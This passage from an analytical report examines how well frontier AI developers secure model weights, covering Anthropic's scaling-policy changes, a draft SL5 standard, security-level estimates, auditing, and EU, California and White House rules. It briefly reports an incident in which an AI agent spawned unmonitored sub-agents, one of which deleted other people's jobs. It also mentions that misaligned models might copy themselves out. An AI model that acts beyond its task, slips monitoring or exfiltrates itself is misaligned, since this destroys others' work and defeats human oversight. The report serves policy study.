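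They reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. They accept that the collective-action problem is real, and would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic must push harder for regulation, since only binding rules could make every competitor pay for the same security.

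Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that a Future of Life Institute review panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". The finding isn't specifically about weight security, but a security tier is a requirement only if the developer has committed to pause when it misses that tier.

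Other critics object to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another considers the change a broken promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replies that people should expect a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that there have been few specifics about who promised what. In the post itself, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was binding.

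In its defence, Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Karnofsky adds that the old rules distorted Anthropic's assessments of its own models, because the company might have had to pause if a model crossed a threshold, and so was under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

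The new policy reduces that pressure by making it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, discussing whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets its own industry-wide standards. It could therefore announce that a model needs SL4 and that it has not reached SL4, then continue without making the weights any safer.

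### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists company decision-makers, national security leaders, chip providers and data centre operators among its participants. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, although the task force notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

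The task force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore devote the first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, to measures that take years to prepare. It contains 43 controls and builds on the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. Its main requirements are:

- **Network:** The company keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave.
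- **Buildings:** The rooms follow US rules for handling intelligence secrets. Wireless devices are banned, and anyone entering alone must have the highest internal clearance, with at least two authorised people present at all times. Metal-shielded racks reduce radio leakage by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.
- **Chips:** AI chips must protect their memory even from the computer that controls them, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering.
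- **Staff:** The company sorts all jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at higher levels. It screens people at the highest level again every 13 months.
- **Suppliers and data:** The company inspects hardware for tampering and holds all outside data in a separate area until it has been screened for attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues leave out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would also need, and plan to add them from existing government rules for high-security systems. They don't set a number for the limit on outgoing data, which would depend on the model's size. They also postpone measures aimed specifically at misaligned models that might try to copy themselves out, although many of the defences against states would also help against such models.

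The draft doesn't cover serving a protected model to the public either, because the network has no outside connections. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to fully automating AI research and that earns more from using them internally than from selling access. Thiergart and colleagues choose SL5 because states would have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having it. At a similar threshold, Anthropic recommends only about SL4, and Google DeepMind recommends its own level 4.

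Three unresolved problems could prevent the design from working. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. No one has a reliable way to detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. It is unclear whether any long-distance connection can withstand attack by a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

The answer to the third question could change how companies train models. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites might therefore be impossible, or might require carrying drives between them every day.

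Chips are a further obstacle. Commercial designs generally aren't meant to stop physical attacks, and on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor. Companies have to ask for stronger features while a chip is still being designed, years before they can install it.

The draft supports part of the feasibility argument. It agrees with RAND that SL5 may require government help, and it relies on research that might not succeed. But it treats SL5 as an engineering programme with known gaps, and much of that programme uses methods that governments already apply to their own secrets. The draft does not show that a company can reach SL5, and it does not estimate the cost.

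The long lead times also weaken the case for waiting until competitors act. If every rival adopted strong protection in 2028, Anthropic's commitment to match them would require it to delay its most capable models until it caught up. Catching up might take a company months if it had already ordered suitable chips and built shielded rooms, but years if it had only done research. Nevo argues that preparing doesn't in itself slow AI development, because a company can build the tools without using them immediately.

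SL5 may not be ready in time even if work on it starts early. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the first year the task force hopes SL5 will be available.

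## What level of security do analysts think developers have reached?

Published estimates put most leading AI developers between SL2 and SL3 in 2025 and at about SL3 in 2026. These estimates describe the protection companies have in place, which a framework can't show. None of them puts a company fully at SL4, and Anthropic's account suggests it hasn't fully reached SL3.

### Three estimates

Dean (2025) assigns a level to each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a range for the industry in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, without saying where each company falls within it. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives one level for all frontier companies.

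| Source | Date of the estimate | Level | Evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | December 2024, published April 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2; Google perhaps at SL3 | An assumption that about 1,000 employees work with the weights; anonymous polls at security workshops, which informed some of the forecasts | "High uncertainty" for many predictions |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 or moving into SL3; a few perhaps starting on SL4; some much lower | Personal judgement | Own estimate, "not publicly stated anywhere" |
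| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | 2026 | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | A general judgement of the industry | Only the word "broadly" |

Dean's rating depends mostly on how many insiders handle the weights. SL3 requires protection against employees, so a company where a thousand people handle the weights every day will probably stay at SL2 however well it defends its network. But the figure of a thousand is an assumption, and a company that had cut it to fifty without announcing the change would deserve a different rating. Dean expected American companies to reach SL3 during 2026, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections that leave their data centres.

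Thiergart seems to be counting security measures, because a company can be "finishing" SL2 or doing "some SL4" only if each level is a list to work through, as in RAND's benchmarks. A developer with a few SL4 measures could then still be at SL2. Thiergart also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this had not completed RAND's SL3 list, which calls for central storage on dedicated devices.

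The apparent progress in the 2026 estimate may only reflect a different author's judgement. The estimate also leaves out the differences between companies that Thiergart described, which matter because a thief who wants any capable model can target the least secure company.

RAND's authors have mostly set an upper limit on the level developers have reached. In their 2024 report, they judged SL5 impossible at the time, and in *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo called for urgent work on defences against states. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, writes that current best practices at frontier developers fall short of SL5. These statements are compatible with a company being anywhere from SL1 to SL4.

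### What Anthropic reports about its own security

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its security programme protects the weights of ASL-3 models against "most non-state attackers". It said that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic's appendix on weight security is the best evidence available about any one developer's level, although it doesn't name a RAND level. The sophisticated insiders it mentions are employees with access, whom SL3 has to stop. So by its own account, Anthropic had not reached the SL3 goal in February 2026, which conflicts with the claim that frontier companies are broadly at SL3.

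Anthropic lists ten controls. Several would fit an SL3 programme or better:

- A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights.
- Limits on transfer rates make it slower and more conspicuous to move terabytes out of sensitive environments.
- Employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- The systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen password is useless on the thief's own computer.

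Anthropic describes its limits on outgoing data as "network-level". These may be weaker than the hardware limits in RAND's SL4 benchmark, since an attacker who takes over the network equipment might be able to remove the network-level limits. Anthropic also redacted part of its description of the two-person rule.

The August 2026 risk report repeated the exclusions. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such insiders and states. The ten controls were the same, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but can't tell whether the limitations matter.

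Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic blocks other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Anthropic's claims about its own security are more believable than those about its competitors. A company gains little by telling customers that its own engineers could steal its main product. But Anthropic can't inspect security at Google or OpenAI, and saying that nobody can stop attacks by governments fits its argument that one company can't solve the problem alone.

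A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a company-wide security push that began in early April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Among other things, it cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

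These changes address both weaknesses Dean stressed, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Estimates of Anthropic's security from before April 2026 are therefore probably out of date. But the August report came after most of this work, and Anthropic still excluded insiders with access. The work may have moved Anthropic closer to SL3, but not all the way to it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that ASL-3 is no longer enough. Anthropic's August report revealed "Model 2", an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and used only internally. Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for leaving state attackers out of scope. Mowshowitz and Anthropic roughly agree on the level of security Anthropic has reached, but disagree on what it should be.

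xAI and Amazon describe their current security in the framework passages that METR quotes, but neither gives a RAND level, so their accounts are harder to use in this comparison.

### Would anyone know about a theft?

No developer covered by these estimates has announced that someone stole the weights of its best model. This is weak evidence of good security, because skilled intruders often go undetected and copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

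Two incidents in Anthropic's August report, as retold in the blogger's review, show how detection can fail. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could use that model for about two weeks before Anthropic found out and cut them off within 90 minutes. They never had access to its weights.

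In the other case, an employee set an AI agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that no one was monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs, which a careful thief would have avoided doing.

Known lapses don't establish a low security level either. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the Mythos Preview incident and a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker reportedly got into the internal messaging system and learned about the company's technology. Neither incident involved model weights. The OpenAI case fits better with Dean's view that algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal. Dean thought a fairly amateur attempt might succeed, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner.

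### Does Anthropic meet its own ASL-3 standard?

The most detailed public dispute about a developer's actual security concerns the companies that host Anthropic's models. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the data centres they run in. Habryka runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared. The argument has four steps:

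1. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 must stop.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team could get to the machines, for example by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a machine without much difficulty.

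Habryka concluded that Anthropic isn't protected against some of the attackers on its own list. He didn't consider this especially reckless and thought such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected because Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, whether or not they were motivated.

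Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception, but declined to discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise replied that the threat was out of scope. Karnofsky counts anyone with authorised access as an insider, including people at partner companies, and doubted that the cloud companies have teams that steal from partners. Habryka answered that nobody consulted outside Anthropic had understood "insider" that way, and that this definition would make the head of a competing company an Anthropic insider. Habryka estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when readers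 would have expected 50 to 100.

Karnofsky then narrowed the exclusion to people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and he didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way. Data centre staff who can touch a machine but have no permission to see the weights were therefore in scope. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them too, but he was not responsible for that judgement and didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

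This reply resolves most of the disagreement about wording. The remaining factual question is whether those staff could copy the weights. Habryka's fourth step has some support, since commercial AI chips generally aren't built to resist physical attack. Anthropic has the relevant evidence but hasn't published it. The public facts don't justify "probably not meeting", but they also don't let an outsider confirm that Anthropic complies.

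The definition of "insider" matters much less for the RAND level. SL3 covers both insiders and industrial espionage, so a data centre technician who could steal the weights would keep Anthropic below SL3 whether or not Anthropic counts the technician as an insider. Exempting the technician could only help Anthropic comply with its own standard.

Critics also objected to the timing of the May 2025 change, which Anthropic called a "minor revision". Eight days later, the company applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). One critic wrote that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but its claim to meet ASL-3 is weaker evidence of security than it would have been if the company had fixed the standard well in advance.

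Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, and its appendix on weight security doesn't specify whether this group includes a cloud company's staff.

### Turning a level into a probability

Some of these disagreements might shrink if each level were defined as a specific probability of stopping a specific kind of attack. Under Dean's definition, a developer meets a level if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. In an online discussion of AI safety plans, one participant proposed a similar definition of SL5, under which a state that made stealing the weights one of its top three cyber operations of the year would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two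 years.

Dean's 95 percent is a higher figure, but it covers a much shorter period. Suppose a state tries to steal the weights every two months, and each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that all 12 attempts over two years fail is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent. A company could therefore meet Dean's standard throughout those two years and still have about a 46 percent chance of losing its weights.

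The table extends the same calculation to other periods. It shows the chance that the weights are still safe, assuming a constant risk.

| Standard | After 2 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% over two months | 95% | 74% | 54% | 21% |
| 80% over two years | 98% | 89% | 80% | 57% |
| 90% over two years | 99% | 95% | 90% | 77% |

The forum proposal allows about a 1 to 2 percent risk of theft over any two months, compared with Dean's 5 percent. A claim such as "95 percent secure against states" therefore means little without a time span.

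The assumption of constant risk is wrong. Repeated attempts aren't independent, so the real chance of surviving two years could be well above 54 percent. It could also be lower, because a state may need a year to place an employee or tamper with a supplier's equipment, and a company could easily pass a two-month test against an attacker who needs ten months to prepare.

How long developers should protect a model also depends on why its theft matters. Protecting a model for five years is a waste if it will be obsolete in one, but a stolen model that could help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous for as long as the weapon does.

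Probabilities make claims about security levels easier to compare. Two experts who say "90 percent" and "40 percent" know that they disagree, which they might not if both said "likely". But the figures are still judgements, not measurements, because no one can have a leading state run a hundred two-year operations and count the failures.

### The objection that no one can reach SL5

In the same discussion, a participant who had worked in formal security rejected the proposed SL5 standard as unattainable. The critic at first took "top three" to mean the state's three highest priorities of any kind, alongside its own survival. The proposer explained that it meant the top three cyber operations, roughly OC5. The critic agreed that this attacker was somewhat weaker but still didn't think anyone could protect a file in use against it for two years.

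The critic's first reason was that RAND's measures leave out many standard spying techniques, and that no measures would be enough short of not creating the model. The second was that companies wouldn't adopt RAND's measures. Complete isolation and strict control of suppliers would practically shut them down, so they would install something much weaker and call it equivalent. The critic had often seen this happen and preferred to prepare for what follows a theft.

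The prediction about companies is the stronger part. Even Thiergart, who thinks SL5 is achievable, believes government-style compartmentalisation would reduce AI companies' productivity too much and says almost no leading engineers would move to a remote data centre. Thiergart hopes to replace such measures with new ones that serve the same purpose, but the critic expects the replacements to be inadequate.

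The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that SL5 is impossible. Some of RAND's experts agreed with the claim, but RAND has since described a closed facility that it thinks engineers could build today. The two positions also partly concern different standards, because RAND's wording for SL5 is looser than the forum proposal. A system might meet RAND's wording while failing far more than 20 percent of the time over two years.

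## How could a claimed level be checked from outside?

To check a claimed RAND level, an independent auditor would have to see confidential security details, test the defences, and compare the results with what the attackers covered by that level can do. No ordinary security certificate involves all of this. The EU and California have rules on how large developers secure model weights, but neither requires a particular RAND level.

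### Why public documents can't settle a level

Many facts a reviewer needs would also help a thief. Suppose a company's alarm goes off when any one machine sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day. A reviewer needs that number to judge how long a theft would take. A thief who knows it can take 9 gigabytes a day from each of 20 machines and steal a terabyte in under six days without triggering the alarm. A list of the employees who approve access to the weights poses the same problem, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to bribe.

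A company can safely publish which attackers it wants to stop, but most of the evidence that it can stop them is in details it has good reason to withhold. One example is the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 risk report.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders can't study them. Some already withhold details of how they think people might misuse a model to build weapons. Public reports also rarely show whether a company softened or left out an unfavourable finding.

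### Certificates and penetration tests

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to deal with them. An outside certification body then audits the result. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body normally returns every year until it expires.

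In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year.

Both are useful evidence that a company follows some of the routine practices it claims to, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. But neither specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop. Under ISO 27001, the company assesses its own risks and decides which ones to accept, so a company that plans only for opportunistic hackers can hold the same certificate as one that plans for organised crime. The certificate might cover the company's public product but not the computers on which it trains its models.

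These certificates fit RAND's SL2 best. They don't require distinctive SL3 measures such as sweeps for planted devices, or the SL4 hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

Newer audit products also test AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate called AIUC-1, for which testers re-examine a company's AI agents every quarter. These tests could reveal an agent that behaves badly, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could steal its weights.

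In a penetration test, a company hires hackers to attack its systems. A successful attack can disprove a claimed level. If three testers with ordinary tools copy the weights in three weeks, the system is not at SL3. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for that level, because real attackers may have far more time. The three testers put in nine person-weeks, while the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 would put in about 130 over three months. Testers also generally won't bribe an administrator, threaten anyone's family or break into a supplier, so a failed attack leaves several of RAND's nine categories of attack untested.

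### Audits with confidential access

Brundage and colleagues propose a more thorough check, which they call frontier AI auditing. An independent auditor would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Theft of model weights falls under information security, one of the proposal's four categories of risk.

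The proposal covers the whole company because an audit of one part can be correct and still mislead. An auditor might find that the public interface has strong authentication and good monitoring for abuse, but never look at where the company stores the weights. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. An auditor could also examine the company's best-known model and miss a customised copy in a customer's data centre.

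Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal information; written statements from the company | Differences between the company's documents and its actual practice | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
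| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; security documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
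| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. The review examined how the models might behave, so it doesn't provide comparable evidence about Anthropic's weight security.

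### How an assurance level differs from a security level

A security level describes how strong the protection is, while an assurance level describes how well someone has checked it. Suppose a developer claims SL3 protection for its best model and says a second employee must approve every request to access the weights.

- At AAL-1, an auditor reads the policy, interviews the head of security and finds nothing that contradicts the claim. If engineers routinely get around the approval rule, the auditor will probably not find out.
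- At AAL-2, the auditor can also examine records and talk to the engineers. This would probably reveal the problem if the auditor happened to sample the right system.
- At AAL-3, the auditor can examine every system that holds the weights. The auditor might conclude that insiders could easily steal them and that the protection is really at SL2.

The AAL-3 audit gives the lowest security level of the three, but its result is the most trustworthy. A customer who saw only the labels "SL3, checked at AAL-1" and "SL2, checked at AAL-3" might wrongly prefer the first developer, whose true level could be SL2 or lower. The similar names of the two scales make this mistake more likely.

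An auditor also needs a standard to check against. RAND's SL3 benchmark could serve as a checklist, and the draft SL5 Standard lists specific controls for the highest level. Google DeepMind's "generally aligned" tiers would be much harder to audit at any assurance level.

Audit results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's general security, once or twice a year. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding about weight storage might lapse when the developer copies the weights to a new cloud provider.

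### Can auditors be secure and independent?

Each auditor with deep access is one more person whom a thief could bribe or hack. This is a particular problem at SL4 and above, where some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on devices that it monitors, and that different auditors see different parts of the business. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both sides keep their information private during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

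The conflict is less severe when auditing weight security than when auditing a model's behaviour, because an auditor can inspect locks, access records and network equipment without handling the weights. But a full description of the defences would also help a thief, so the auditor's files would need strong protection.

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them financially dependent on those companies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could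 carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit from its adoption.

### Who would set the standard and who would check it?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

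They then outlined three possible compliance systems for AI developers and a fourth approach that relies on self-regulation.

| Approach | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | What happens if a company fails | Security achieved, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the US Department of Commerce, under a law passed by Congress | Government, through audits, inspections and its own penetration tests | Penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High |
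| Authorisation for federal use | Government, through its purchasing rules; stricter for more sensitive uses | An outside assessor, before the government authorises the developer | Loss of the authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium, using practices developed by the industry | An outside auditor, then a committee of the consortium | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
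| Self-regulation with government help | Each company for itself, though industry and government may write shared standards | No one has a general duty to check; companies may get access to government testers | No formal penalty | Low |

Mitch and colleagues list protection against states among the requirements only for the first approach, which makes it the most promising way to check a claim of SL4 or SL5. Government testers may also know methods that private companies don't, which would make their attacks more realistic. The disadvantage is cost, since every developer of a high-risk model would have to comply.

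Authorisation for federal use would be easier for industry to accept, but it would cover only companies that want to sell to the government. A developer that earned most from using its best model internally could decide that federal contracts weren't worth the trouble. It might then avoid the checks just when its weights had become most valuable.

Industry certification depends even more on companies wanting to take part, so the consortium would be under pressure to keep its standard low. Mitch and colleagues envisage a public register of certified companies, which could still help outsiders. If certificates referred to RAND levels, outsiders could look up a developer's level and who had checked it.

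Mitch and colleagues think government enforcement may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, and that lighter systems make more sense if the risks are smaller. Their ratings are judgements based on the case studies and interviews, because none of these systems existed for AI when they wrote.

### What EU and California rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. Its Commitment 6 covers protection against theft and unauthorised access.

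Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. Signatories then adopt the measures listed in an appendix, or substitutes that serve the same purpose, to meet the goal. RAND similarly separates security goals from benchmarks. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

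The third draft of the code, from March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 security goal or an equivalent. The final text leaves out the RAND levels and has each company define its own goal. The drafters may have hesitated to base a legal code on a scale that RAND didn't design for compliance. A firm SL3 requirement would also have been hard to meet, as Anthropic's February 2026 account of its insider risk suggests.

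The final wording could fit a range of RAND levels. "Non-state external threats" is about as vague as xAI's "motivated non-state actor", so a company could choose a goal well below SL3. The duty to name attackers is still an improvement over frameworks such as OpenAI's, which name none. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but may publish only summaries with sensitive details removed. The AI Office can therefore judge much better than the public whether a company's measures match its goal.

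California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers unauthorised modification or transfer of unreleased weights by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers can remove details from the published version to protect their security or trade secrets, but they must keep the complete version for five years.

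The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives published security promises legal force, but it may also encourage vague ones, because a developer that promises to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" takes on more legal risk than one that promises "rigorous security protocols".

The two sets of rules differ on what a company must report after a theft. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days. In California, the theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign state could steal a developer's weights and the developer would have no duty under that definition to tell California.

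Brundage and colleagues find that the California law and the EU code both fully cover information security as a risk category. This gives auditors a legal reason to examine how well model weights are secured.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

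The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the six companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for their technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

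Neither the deadline for auditors nor the one for minimum standards refers to protecting model weights. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying auditors will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to keep models aligned and prevent them from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Mascellino lists cybersecurity with biological and chemical threats among the risks in the accord, but as a danger from what models can do. A company could still ask its auditor to examine weight security. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres host Anthropic's models, are not signatories.

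The accord also doesn't define who counts as a qualified auditor or what makes one independent. Desai warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to examine so little that it misses major risks. Desai's company, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the concern about narrow audits applies to model weights. A signatory could hire an auditor on time and publish a favourable report on how its models behave without anyone having checked whether an employee could copy the weights.
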